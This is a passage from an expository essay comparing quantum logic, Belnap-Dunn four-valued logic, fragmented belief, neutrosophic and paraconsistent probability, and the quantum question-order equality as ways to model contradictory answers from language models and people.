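The theorem does not apply to the two bridge questions, because lines in a plane can all be given fixed truth values. To apply it to a language model, we would need questions with at least three mutually exclusive answers, some of them shared between questions, and evidence that the answers have the required geometry. Even then, the theorem would show only that the model's answers cannot all have truth values that are fixed in advance and independent of which questions go together. Within any one block, A and not-A would still exclude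 each other.

### Questions without sharp answers

All the propositions so far are sharp, meaning some states make them certain and others impossible. Dalla Chiara and Giuntini's *Quantum Logics* also covers unsharp quantum logics, including a "paraconsistent quantum logic". Unsharp propositions are called effects. An effect E assigns each state a probability of "yes", which doesn't have to reach 0 or 1 in any state. Its negation has probability 1 − P(E), and E implies F if P(E) is at most P(F) in every state.

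An effect E can have probability ½ in every state, like the toss of a fair coin. Its negation then also has probability ½ in every state, so E and not-E are the same effect. "E and not-E" is therefore E, which is not absurd and does not imply everything. For example, it does not imply the sharp proposition A, because A has a probability below ½ in some states.

A noisy question about A behaves similarly. Suppose it returns "yes" with probability 0.7 when A is certain and 0.3 when not-A is certain. An effect with probability 0.3 in every state implies both the noisy question and its negation, so the absurd proposition is not the only effect that implies both.

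However, the probability of such a contradiction can never exceed ½, because anything that implies both E and not-E has a probability of at most P(E) and at most 1 − P(E), and one of these is no greater than ½. If belief requires a probability above ½, this logic doesn't allow anyone to believe both E and not-E at once. According to *Algebraic hierarchy of logics unifying fuzzy logic and quantum logic* (2007), these violations of non-contradiction come from ambiguous pieces of knowledge, which fits the calculation.

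An unsharp question can reasonably describe a language model that gives different answers when the same prompt is repeated, but it does not explain why one prompt reliably produces "yes" and another "no". If the effect and the state are both fixed, the probability of "yes" is the same for both prompts, so the modeller again has to let the prompt change either the effect or the state.

### "Tall and not tall"

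People sometimes accept sentences that look like contradictions. Alxatib and Pelletier showed participants five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches, and asked them to mark sentences about each man as true, false or "can't tell". Some participants called both "tall" and "not tall" false for a man of medium height, and in about half of those cases they called "tall and not tall" true.

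Blutner, Pothos and Bruza (2013), in *A Quantum Probability Perspective on Borderline Vagueness*, offer a quantum explanation. They acknowledge that ordinary quantum negation would make "tall and not tall" absurd, so they represent "true" and "false" by two separate subspaces that are neither orthogonal nor compatible. Because "false" is no longer the orthogonal complement of "true", the sentence combines two overlapping judgements, and the contradiction becomes possible.

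Blutner and colleagues compared this model with a classical one on the line-up data. The classical model's predictions differed significantly from the observed answers, with a chi-square of 33.5 on 16 degrees of freedom (lower values mean a closer fit). The quantum model had the same number of free parameters and a chi-square of 5.3. They concluded that any model based on classical probability would fail.

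That conclusion is too strong. The quantum model adds "interference" terms only to a divisor that all three acceptance probabilities share, so the terms raise or lower the predicted acceptance of "tall", "not tall" and "tall and not tall" in the same proportion. The three probabilities then no longer have to add up to 1. In the classical model they must, because it treats the three acceptances as mutually exclusive. But a participant can accept more than one of the sentences, and ordinary probability theory allows for that. The comparison was also uneven, because the quantum model assumed that 15% of answers were "can't tell", whereas the classical model ignored such answers.

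Neither model distinguishes "tall and not tall" from "neither tall nor not tall", although participants accepted the second more readily. Sozzo (2013), in *A Quantum Probability Explanation in Fock Space for Borderline Contradictions*, fitted a differently structured quantum model to the same experiment. In Sozzo's view, "tall and not tall" is not really a logical contradiction, because the combination expresses a new concept.

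Vagueness could explain some conflicts between a language model's answers in different conversations. "Safe" has borderline cases, and a model might draw the line in different places. If so, it should also be more likely to accept "safe and not safe" in a single prompt when the bridge is a borderline case than when it is clearly sound or clearly dangerous. Testing this would require vague words and cases that range from clear to borderline. Vagueness is a poor explanation, however, of a verdict that reverses when "yes" and "no" swap roles.

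### Concepts joined with negations

Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz (2015), in *Quantum Structure of Negation and Conjunction in Human Thought*, asked 40 colleagues and friends to classify 24 items for each of four pairs of concepts, such as fruits and vegetables. They also judged the pairs with one or both concepts negated. The table shows the share of participants who counted each item as a member, for some of the examples highlighted in the paper. The column of averages is added for comparison.

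| Item | Concepts | First | Second | Average | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Fruits, vegetables | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Broccoli | Fruits, vegetables | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Prize bull | Pets, farmyard animals | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Goldfish | Not pets, not farmyard animals | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Olive | Fruits, vegetables | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

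In classical probability, the share for "both together" cannot exceed the smaller of the two separate shares, but it does in every row. The four combinations (A and B, A and not-B, not-A and B, not-A and not-B) should also add up to 1. For a guard dog judged as a pet and a farmyard animal, their sum was 2.03. Across items and concepts, the excess over 1 usually fell within a narrow band, which the researchers put at 0.64 to 0.97.

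Aerts and colleagues regard this regularity as strong evidence for their model, in which a negated concept has its own vector. One part of the model represents a conjunction by adding the two concepts' vectors, which gives the average of their separate shares plus an interference term. The other part follows classical rules. But averaging alone explains most of the excess. If people average the two shares, the shares for the four combinations add up to the total of those for A, not-A, B and not-B, which is about 2 when each concept and its negation add up to about 1. Averaging cannot explain the olive, whose share for the conjunction is higher than its share for either concept alone.

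No item in the experiment joined a concept with its own negation, so the data do not show whether people accept "fruit and not fruit". If everyone calls an apple a fruit and nobody calls it "not fruit", the model's interference term is zero. Oddly, the part of the model that adds vectors then gives "fruit and not fruit" a share of 0.5. Only a heavy weight on the classical part can bring the prediction close to zero.

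Giving "not safe" its own vector would allow a language model to endorse "safe" and "not safe" with probabilities that do not add up to 1. This could accommodate many of the yes-no results, but it does not predict which models will tend to affirm and which will tend to deny.

### True in one conversation and false in another

Ghose and Patra propose a different logic, which ties every verdict to the condition under which it holds. They use the Jain tradition's example of a clay pot that is black before firing and red afterwards, so "the pot is red" is false before firing and true afterwards. Their seven values are the possible combinations of true, false and indeterminate, each tied to its own condition. If a model calls the bridge safe in one conversation and unsafe in another, its verdict that the bridge is safe would be "true in context 1 and false in context 2", which is consistent.

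This accurately describes the two conversations, but ordinary logic can already express it. Ghose and Patra write the combined verdict as two conditionals, "if the first condition holds, then p" and "if the second condition holds, then not-p". This is the conservative approach of adding the context as a variable, and it makes no prediction about a third conversation. It also doesn't help when a model asserts both p and not-p in one answer under the same conditions. We need a logic such as Belnap's, which has a value for "both true and false", to describe that answer without every statement following from it.

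## Which logics do allow contradictory beliefs at once?

In quantum logic, as in classical logic, a contradiction implies every proposition. Logicians call this explosion, and a logic for a language model that accepts both p and not-p has to block it. All paraconsistent logics do, but they have little else in common, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains. The two approaches that suit language models best are Belnap and Dunn's logic, which lets a proposition be both supported and opposed, and theories of fragmented belief, which keep the opposing beliefs in separate fragments.

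### From a contradiction to anything

Suppose a record contains both "the bridge is safe" (p) and "the bridge is not safe" (not-p). Let q be any unrelated claim, such as "the moon is hollow". Classical logic gets from the record to q in four steps:

1. p, from the record.
2. p or q, because an "or" statement is true if one part is true.
3. not-p, from the record.
4. q, because step 2 says that p or q is true and step 3 rules out p.

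According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William of Soissons discovered this argument in the twelfth century. Nobody in antiquity seems to have accepted explosion, and it became standard only when logic took mathematical form in the late nineteenth century.

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every claim, a rule called explosion. Yet a language model that contradicts itself about a bridge does not go on to claim that the moon is hollow. Defenders of classical logic can reply that explosion concerns what a believer is committed to, whether or not the believer draws the conclusion. But if contradictory beliefs commit a model to everything, we learn nothing about the model from its commitments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* therefore distinguishes inconsistency, a structural feature that may deserve repair or study, from incoherence, which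 means that a theory has gone disastrously wrong.

One can block the argument by rejecting step 4, as the Cologne School of logicians did in the late fifteenth century, and as in Belnap and Dunn's logic. One can also accept every step but not allow p and not-p as premises in the same argument, as in theories of fragmented belief.

### Belnap and Dunn's four values

In 1977 Nuel Belnap, building on work by J. Michael Dunn, described a logic for a computer that answers questions from a database whose sources may disagree. *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (Antunes and Rodrigues, 2024) explains that the logic's four values record what the computer "has been told". A statement is "true" if the computer has been told only that it is true, "false" if told only that it is false, "both" if told both, and "neither" if told nothing. These values describe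 the database, so assigning "both" to the statement "the bridge is safe" does not imply that the bridge can really be safe and unsafe.

Jakl (2025), in *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science*, writes each value as a pair, with support first and opposition second. True is (1, 0), false is (0, 1), both is (1, 1) and neither is (0, 0). Negation swaps the two numbers. "A and B" has support if both A and B have it, and opposition if at least one of them does. "A or B" has support if at least one of them has it, and opposition if both do. These rules produce the following table.

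| A | not-A | A and B, if B is true | A and B, if B is both | A and B, if B is neither | A and B, if B is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | both | neither | false |
| both | both | both | both | false | false |
| neither | neither | neither | false | neither | false |
| false | true | false | false | false | false |

An inference is valid if the conclusion has support whenever all the premises do. Let "the bridge is safe" be both true and false, and "the moon is hollow" be only false. Then "the bridge is safe or the moon is hollow" has the value (1, 1), so it has support, as does "the bridge is not safe". But "the moon is hollow" has no support, so step 4 fails. Normally, if "p or q" is true, denying p means q must be true. Here the database still contains support for p after the denial, and that is the only support for "p or q".

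The contradiction also leaves the database's other entries unchanged. If "the bridge has needed major repairs" is listed as true, it stays true. "Safe and repaired" gets the value "both", so the user can correctly see that part of the statement is in dispute. This logic gives up explosion but, unlike quantum logic, keeps the distributive law.

Surprisingly, the table makes "A and B" false when A is both true and false and B is neither. This is because whatever counts against A also counts against "A and B", and nothing supports B. *How a computer might think* (Basu, 2026) instead reads "neither" as "not known yet", which makes "A and B" not known yet too, because B may still turn out true. Under this reading, however, the distributive law also fails, and "A or B" no longer follows from A.

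Belnap and Dunn's own logic also blocks some ordinary inferences. Suppose the inspector came on Monday or Tuesday, and did not come on Monday. In this logic, it does not follow that the inspector came on Tuesday, because "the inspector came on Monday" might have the value "both". This form of argument is invalid even where nobody has found a contradiction. Antunes and Rodrigues add that the logic has no "if" that lets one infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B", although extensions can add one.

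### Beliefs that never meet

In 1948 the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski developed a logic for discussions in which the participants disagree with one another but each is consistent. The encyclopedia article *Paraconsistent Logics* explains that his system counts a statement as true if it holds at some possible world. If p holds at one world and not-p at another, the discussion contains both, but "p and not-p" holds at no world. The system therefore rejects the rule that A and B together yield "A and B". Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom, in *The Logic of Inconsistency*, similarly merge consistent worlds into an inconsistent one. Whatever is true in either original world is true in the merged one, but a conjunction is true there only if the whole conjunction is true in one of the original worlds.

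David Lewis applied the idea to one person's beliefs in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). Norby's *Against fragmentation* adapts Lewis's example to a man called Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north-south, that Banana Street runs east-west, and that the two are parallel. When he gives directions, he sometimes relies on the first two beliefs and sometimes on the third, but he never has all three in mind at once. On Lewis's account, the beliefs belong to separate fragments. Each fragment is consistent and obeys Boolean logic, and only some fragments guide Magellan at any time.

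Magellan can therefore believe p in one fragment and not-p in another without believing "p and not-p". If he believed that conjunction within a single fragment, explosion would return. Fragmentation also prevents harmless combinations. If one fragment contains the year a bridge opened and another contains the building methods of that period, no conclusion about how the bridge was built follows until the fragments are combined.

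This is sometimes the right result. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who can give Beatrice Ogden's apartment number when he hears her name but cannot recall her name when he hears the number. Jack has the information for one purpose but not for another. Similarly, most people know the word "dreamt" but have to think hard when someone asks for an English word ending in "mt".

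Classical probability can model some inconsistent beliefs without fragments or a new logic. Magellan's three beliefs cannot all be true, but he could consider three equally likely cases, with a different belief false in each, and so give each belief a probability of two-thirds. If belief requires a probability of only 0.6, he then believes all three. The preface paradox has the same structure, since an author believes every claim in a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, disputes that the author's rational beliefs are inconsistent. However, classical probability cannot put both p and not-p above one-half, so modelling belief in a flat contradiction requires something more.

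### One model in two conversations

Suppose a language model, given the same evidence, says in one conversation that a bridge is safe and in another that it is not. A Belnap computer that treats the conversations as two sources gives the value "both" to "the bridge is safe" and also to "the bridge is safe and not safe", so it accepts both statements. On the fragmented account, each conversation draws on its own consistent fragment of the model's beliefs, and the model accepts the conjunction in neither conversation.

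A researcher could therefore ask the model in one prompt whether the bridge is both safe and not safe. The closest available evidence favours fragments. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested generally accepted outright contradictions least often, although they were judging what another speaker said. A defender of the four values might answer that the values describe the pooled record and don't predict what happens in any one conversation. In that case, the values summarise the record without describing what the model believes.

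Fragments also fit the way models work, since separate conversations share no memory. If a user pastes the earlier answer into the later conversation, where the model has contradicted it, one would expect the model to withdraw one of the claims or explain the difference. Belnap's logic does not require either. The test is imperfect, since a model might withdraw its claim only because it tends to agree with users.

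The four values work better than fragments when one answer contradicts itself, as when a text dates the bridge's opening to both 1931 and 1936. Using fragments would mean assigning separate ones to different paragraphs, which seems contrived when the model has both paragraphs in its context.

Neither account works well when a model's answers vary by chance. If a model answers "yes" 95% of the time and "no" the rest, a computer that records every answer will eventually store "both", as it would for a model that splits evenly between the two. Someone has to decide how many answers count as a verdict before applying the logic.

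### Asking a model to verify and to refute

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) describes a working reasoner built on Belnap's idea. For each simple claim, the reasoner prompts a language model twice, once to check whether it can verify the claim and once to check whether it can refute it. The two replies determine which of the four values the claim gets. In one of the paper's examples, the model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whose discovery counts.

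They tested the two prompts on six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 800 question-and-answer pairs from two factual-knowledge benchmarks. The models both verified and refuted about 30% of the answers. The larger models could neither verify nor refute about 11%, and the smaller ones about 20%.

Accepting a verdict only when the two replies agreed raised the score, which averages performance on true and false answers, by about six percentage points over a single true-or-false question. But the two-prompt method gave verdicts on only 50 to 59% of the pairs, while the single-question method judged all of them, so some of the gain may come from skipping hard cases. A fairer comparison would let the single-question method skip the same number of pairs, for example those on which the model was least confident.

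Allen and colleagues interpret "both" as a real contradiction in the model's knowledge that no rewording could remove, but their own figures give reason to doubt this. With one style of prompt, on one of the benchmarks, the GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of answers and did neither for almost none. The Claude models did both for 20% and neither for 30%. A tendency to report success at whatever task the prompt sets would produce the GPT pattern, and a tendency to report failure would produce more "neither" results. Huang found comparable biases towards affirming and denying in newer models. Prompt style also seems to matter, since the average rate of "both" across the three model families was about 44% with this style and about 30% across all three styles.

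The medication-safety test involved a different kind of contradiction. The researchers entered 200 facts about particular drugs and 28 general rules, some of them deliberately false. One false rule was that benzodiazepines are not addictive. From this rule and the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine, the program inferred that Valium is not addictive. It then queried GPT-4o, which could refute the claim but not verify it, so the program had evidence for the claim from the rule and evidence against it from the model.

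The program inferred 712 statements in this way and found 92 contradictions. Of these, 25 came from a rule that opioids are not addictive and 11 from a rule that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. None of the contradictions spread to unrelated conclusions. The result shows that a paraconsistent reasoner can keep working with a flawed set of rules and identify the disputed claims. It does not show that GPT-4o holds 92 contradictory beliefs, because the conflicts were between the model and rules the researchers had planted. A much simpler program could also have flagged them by comparing each inferred statement with the model's verdict. The logic adds the ability to keep reasoning afterwards, and Allen and colleagues leave a comparison with classical reasoners to future work.

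They also prove that the reasoner still derives every valid conclusion, and only valid ones, when a language model is placed inside it. The proof requires each claim to keep one value throughout, so the program takes a majority vote over the model's repeated replies, stores the result permanently and never queries the model about that claim again. This is sensible engineering, but it removes the variation between prompts and runs that a theory of the model's behaviour would have to explain.

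### Three numbers for every statement

The four values have no degrees, but neutrosophic logic, which Florentin Smarandache introduced in the 1990s, gives every statement three numbers from 0 to 1, for truth (T), indeterminacy (I) and falsity (F). Unlike the probabilities of three exclusive outcomes, these numbers don't have to add up to 1. In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) asked four older GPT models to rate five statements with these three numbers, five times each. T + I + F exceeded 1 in 66 of the 100 replies, a result they call "hyper-truth".

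The prompt encouraged such totals by telling the models that a statement can be partly true, partly false and partly indeterminate at the same time, and by stating twice that the numbers need not sum to 1. A second prompt required a sum of exactly 1, which made hyper-truth impossible. The contrast between the two prompts therefore shows that the models followed instructions. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache largely concede this, writing that they do not claim to have found a hidden variable inside the models.

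They nevertheless treat 66% as evidence of a preference for high totals, because they wrongly calculate that random numbers would total more than 1 half the time. Combinations that total at most 1 fill a corner of the unit cube with volume 1/6, so three independent random numbers total more than 1 in 5/6 of cases, or about 83%. The GPT models' totals exceeded 1 less often than that. In a replication that the paper cites, totals from five other companies' models exceeded 1 in 84% of cases, almost exactly the random rate. The models were not necessarily answering at random, but the percentages provide no evidence of contradictory beliefs.

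A total above 1 does not necessarily involve a contradiction, because the total includes indeterminacy. Truth and falsity alone are a better guide. The table shows the average rating for each, and T + F calculated from those averages.

| Statement | Total above 1 | Average T | Average F | T + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to save an innocent life is right and wrong at once | 95% | 0.61 | 0.47 | 1.08 |
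| It will rain in New York tomorrow | 70% | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| John is 1.75 metres tall, therefore John is tall | 60% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| The number of stars is even | 55% | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| This sentence is false | 50% | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

Only the statement about lying has an average T + F above 1, and only just. The researchers had predicted a very high rate of hyper-truth for "This sentence is false", a classic paradox, but it had the lowest rate of the five. A forecast of rain, which is uncertain but not contradictory, had the second-highest. The ratings differ between kinds of statement, so they carry some information. With only one example of each kind, however, the difference could depend on the wording of the statement about lying, which itself asserts a conflict. A more informative test would be whether a high T + F predicts that a model will change its verdict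 in another conversation.

### Contradictions with degrees

Paraconsistent probability adds degrees under stricter rules. The version for Belnap and Dunn's logic divides a total of 1 into pure belief, pure disbelief, conflict and uncertainty. The probability of p is belief plus conflict, and the probability of not-p is disbelief plus conflict. For example, give "the bridge is safe" a belief of 0.4, a disbelief of 0.2, a conflict of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Then

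P(safe) = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7,

P(not safe) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5,

P(safe and not safe) = 0.3.

The first two probabilities add up to 1.2, and the excess over 1 equals conflict minus uncertainty. The contradiction has a positive probability, which is impossible in classical or standard quantum probability.

*Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, August 2026) extends this scheme from four parts to six. It splits belief and disbelief into reliable and ordinary parts, where "reliable" means roughly that the believer is unwilling to reconsider. Explosion applies again to reliable statements, so beliefs can conflict only where the believer is still willing to reconsider. The paper proves that its axioms match its models and works out how the probabilities should change with new evidence.

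The reliable part could be useful for language models, since some of their answers barely respond to wording or pressure and others change easily. But a researcher would first have to measure the parts. Suppose a model says "yes" 70% of the time when asked whether the bridge is safe, and 50% of the time when asked whether it is unsafe. These figures fit the example above, but they also fit any level of conflict between 0.2 and 0.5 if the other parts are adjusted to match. Asking about "safe and not safe" would determine the level of conflict in theory, but the wording of that question may trigger its own bias.

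### Which answer comes out

These logics can store a model's contradictory answers safely, but they don't predict those answers. Suppose one model says "no" both when asked whether an act is right and when asked whether it is wrong, while another says "yes" both times. If a "no" counts as evidence for the opposite answer, Belnap's scheme assigns "both" to each model, although their biases are opposite. If a "no" means only that the model cannot confirm the claim, as in Allen and colleagues' prompts, the first model gets "neither". The researcher chooses between these readings, and neither predicts how the models will answer a question worded a third way.

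Norby makes a similar objection to fragmented belief. On this theory, people act on a belief when its fragment is active. But if "active" means only that the fragment is guiding their behaviour, this just means that people act on a belief when they act on it. The theory can make predictions only if it specifies what activates each fragment. Psychologists have found some conditions that affect memory, such as how recently a person last recalled something and whether a cue is present. Norby argues that such findings then explain the behaviour without any need for fragments. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, defends the approach but counts building such models among its unsolved problems.

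Elga and Rayo have a partial answer. They describe a believer with a table that pairs each kind of situation with the information available in it. For example, Jack's table has one row for hearing a name and another for hearing an apartment number. They accept that a table with a separate row for every slight variation would merely list behaviour. A good table has enough rows to be accurate but few enough to reveal a pattern.

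Such a table could describe a language model and predict its answers to untried prompts if one row covered, say, every question with "no" printed last. It would also be a classical model with the context as a variable, especially since Elga and Rayo prefer to put probabilities in the rows. Huang's equations already make such predictions, and they also predict how often each answer occurs.

Belnap and Dunn's logic also has trouble with heuristic judgements. Belnap's computer records that it has been told something, but not how familiar or typical it seemed, so the logic cannot explain why a familiar city name is chosen over an unfamiliar one. It also does not allow the conjunction fallacy, in which someone judges "A and B" more probable than A. Whatever supports "A and B" also supports A, so in paraconsistent probability, as in classical probability, P(A and B) can never exceed P(A).

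## How does quantum probability model the effect of context?

Unlike the paraconsistent logics, quantum probability gives a rule for how likely each answer is. The context it mainly models is the set of questions a respondent has already answered, and it assumes that each answer changes the state that produces the next one. This assumption leads to an exact prediction about order effects, the QQ equality, which researchers have tested on surveys of people.

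### From a state to an answer

Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, base the standard model on four rules:

1. An arrow of length 1, the state vector, represents the respondent's beliefs.
2. A subspace represents each possible answer, and the subspaces for "yes" and "no" to the same question are perpendicular.
3. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the state's projection onto that answer's subspace.
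4. After an answer, the projection becomes the new state, stretched back to length 1.

A projector is an operation that projects an arrow onto a line by dropping a perpendicular from the arrow's tip to the line. If the arrow makes an angle θ with the line, its projection has length cos θ, so the answer has probability cos² θ. The opposite answer has probability sin² θ, and the two probabilities add up to 1.

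In the earlier bridge example, the line for "yes" to A (safe) is at 0 degrees and the line for "yes" to B (repaired) is at 30 degrees. If the state lies at 60 degrees, the probability of a "yes" is cos² 60° = 0.25 for A when A comes first, and cos² 30° = 0.75 for B when B comes first.

Now ask A and then B. A "yes" to A moves the state to 0 degrees, from where B gets a "yes" with probability 0.75. A "no" to A moves it to 90 degrees, from where B gets a "yes" with probability 0.25. The total probability of a "yes" to B is

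0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375,

which is half of what it was when B came first. In the other order, the same calculation raises the probability of a "yes" to A from 0.25 to 0.625.

| Answers | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| A yes, B yes | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |
| A yes, B no | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| A no, B yes | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| A no, B no | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| Marginal: A yes | 0.25 | 0.625 |
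| Marginal: B yes | 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.75 |

The quantum model computes both columns from two angles, one for the state and one between the lines. A classical model with a separate distribution for each order would need six numbers.

The order matters because A and B are incompatible, meaning that projecting onto A's line and then B's gives a different result from projecting onto B's and then A's. If the order made no difference, the projectors would "commute", and the model would predict no order effect. Wang and Busemeyer expect incompatibility mainly when a pair of questions is unfamiliar and people have to construct an answer on the spot.

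The four rules make no prediction about changes in wording or answer labels, such as those in Huang's experiments.

### Why the answers disagree equally often

In the table, A and B receive different answers with probability 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.25 in both orders. Each of the two rows where the answers differ also has the same probability in both orders, but only because the state is at 60 degrees. With the state at 45 degrees, the two rows have probabilities of 0.125 and 0.125 when A comes first, and about 0.017 and 0.233 when B comes first, though the total is still 0.25 in both orders.

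This holds for any state and any pair of yes-no questions, in any number of dimensions. The proof uses only Pythagoras' theorem and the fact that the probability of two answers in a row is the squared length of the state after projecting it twice, without rescaling it in between.

Let a be the state's projection onto "yes" to A, b its projection onto "yes" to B, and d = a − b. The vector d is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one in the B-no subspace and one in the B-yes subspace.

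- The B-no part of d comes entirely from a, because b lies in the B-yes subspace. It is the state projected onto A-yes and then B-no, so its squared length is P(A yes, then B no).
- The B-yes part of d is the B-yes part of a, minus b. Since the state is the sum of a and its A-no projection, this difference is the B-yes part of the A-no projection with its direction reversed. Its squared length is P(A no, then B yes).

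By Pythagoras, the squared length of d is the sum of these two probabilities. Exchanging A and B reverses the direction of d but leaves its length the same, so

P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes) = P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes).

According to the QQ equality, the answers to the two questions differ equally often in both orders, so they also match equally often. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) uses the second form. An order effect can turn "no to both" into "yes to both", but it cannot change their combined frequency. The equality still holds when responses are pooled, so it should hold for a large group whose members have different states and different angles between their lines, provided that the question order is randomly assigned.

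The prediction is exact but narrow. Asking the two questions in both orders gives six independent answer frequencies, and the equality determines one of them from the other five. It does not predict which answer will become more common when the order changes, or by how much. In *The Quantum Question Equality*, Yearsley thinks the result is unlikely to extend to more than two questions or more than two answers.

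### Clinton, Gore and 70 national surveys

In a September 1997 poll, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half of them heard the Clinton question first. Wang and Busemeyer analysed the respondents who answered "yes" or "no" to both questions, 447 in one order and 432 in the other.

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
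| Yes to both | 0.490 | 0.563 |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Clinton no, Gore yes | 0.177 | 0.199 |
| No to both | 0.289 | 0.213 |
| Answers disagree | 0.221 | 0.225 |

Clinton did better when he came second (59% instead of 53%), and Gore did worse (67% instead of 76%). The rate of disagreement stayed the same to within 0.3 percentage points. That close a match is partly luck, since chance alone would typically produce a difference of nearly 3 points with samples of this size. Even so, nothing obvious about the order effect required disagreement to stay the same.

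In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) extended the test to 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and reported strong support for the equality. Two laboratory experiments by Wang and Busemeyer bring the total to 72 data sets.

The surveys are less varied than their number suggests. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016) lists the questions. In 26 of the surveys, respondents rated the president and the state of the country, and in another 15 they rated the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. At least seven data sets show no significant order effect. These are weak tests of the quantum model, because the equality holds automatically when order makes no difference. Small samples can also hide a failure of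 the equality. In one of the laboratory experiments, on racial hostility, the disagreement rates in the two question orders were 35% and 28%, but with only 224 usable participants the difference was not statistically significant.

One Gallup poll outside the 72 clearly violated the equality. In 1999, interviewers asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Respondents gave different answers for the two players 34% of the time when asked about Rose first and 19% of the time when asked about Jackson first, a gap of more than five standard errors. Wang and Busemeyer attribute this to the interviewers explaining the gambling allegations against each player before asking about him, whereas their derivation assumes that only the previous answer changes the state.

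The explanation is plausible, but Wang and Busemeyer offered it after the poll's results were published. A new poll could test it by giving respondents all the background before the first question. If the gap remained, the information given between the questions could not be the cause.

Wang and Busemeyer argue that Bayesian models and Markov models (in which each step depends only on the current state) do not generally satisfy the QQ equality. However, some classical models do, and *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes one that also produces order effects. The surveys therefore support a symmetry that the quantum model predicted in advance, but they do not establish that modelling people's judgements requires quantum probability.

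### One line for each answer

The plane makes stronger predictions than the QQ equality. Whichever answer the respondent gives first, the state ends up on one of the four lines, and only the angle between the lines affects the second answer. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues derive what they call the Grand Reciprocity, or GR, equations:

P(B yes | A yes) = P(A yes | B yes) = P(B no | A no) = P(A no | B no).

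The answer after the vertical bar is the one given first. In the bridge example, all four probabilities are cos² 30° = 0.75. They should also be equal in the Clinton-Gore poll, but the figures in the table give 0.92, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.89 when Clinton is A and Gore is B. The poll therefore rules out the simplest version of the model, even though it fits the QQ equality so well.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues found the same problem in 65 of the 72 data sets, where at least one of the six pairwise comparisons between these probabilities failed after correction for the number of comparisons. The other seven data sets showed no order effect, so a quantum model was unnecessary for them.

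Differences between respondents could explain some of the failures. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that the GR equations hold for a group even if each person has a different angle between the lines. But their proof gives every respondent equal weight, whereas surveys measure P(B yes | A yes) only among people who said "yes" to A.

Suppose that half the respondents have the same "yes" line for both questions and start on it, so they always say "yes". The other half have lines 45 degrees apart and start on the A-no line. Each half satisfies the equations, but the pooled data do not. When A comes first, the first half all say "yes" to it and the second half all say "no", so P(B yes | A yes) is 1 and P(B no | A no) is 0.5. Repeated runs of one prompt on one language model would avoid this problem, as long as a single pair of lines describes all the runs.

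Brody (2024), in *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter*, points out another limit on models with one line per answer. In these models, no answer to the second question asked can be more probable than the most likely answer to the first. Results from an Ipsos poll of 2,158 British adults exceeded this limit. In one half of the sample, 52% said they were worried about young people without jobs, and 81% then said they were worried about teenage crime. The Clinton-Gore poll also exceeded it, since 53% said "yes" to Clinton and 67% then said "yes" to Gore.

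In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer and Wang (2017) reply that models with one line per answer are only "toy" models for drawing pictures, and that serious models use larger subspaces. For example, in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025) imagine a person with 101 possible degrees of relaxation, who says "relaxed" for any of the 50 above the midpoint. Two people who both say "relaxed" can then end up in different states and answer the next question differently. The GR equations and Brody's limit no longer apply, but the QQ equality still does.

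This reply is legitimate, because Wang and Busemeyer allowed for larger subspaces from the start, but it gives up predictions that could have failed. It also removes a test they had proposed, which uses the angles between A and B and between B and C to predict the order effect for A and C, because that test assumes that all three questions lie in one plane. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2015) instead replaces the quantum probability rule with a more general one, and shows that such a model can also satisfy the QQ equality.

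### Asking the first question again

Suppose someone says that Clinton is honest, answers the question about Gore, and is then asked about Clinton again. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, expect nearly everyone to repeat their first answer, which they call "response replicability". The standard quantum model cannot produce both response replicability and an order effect.

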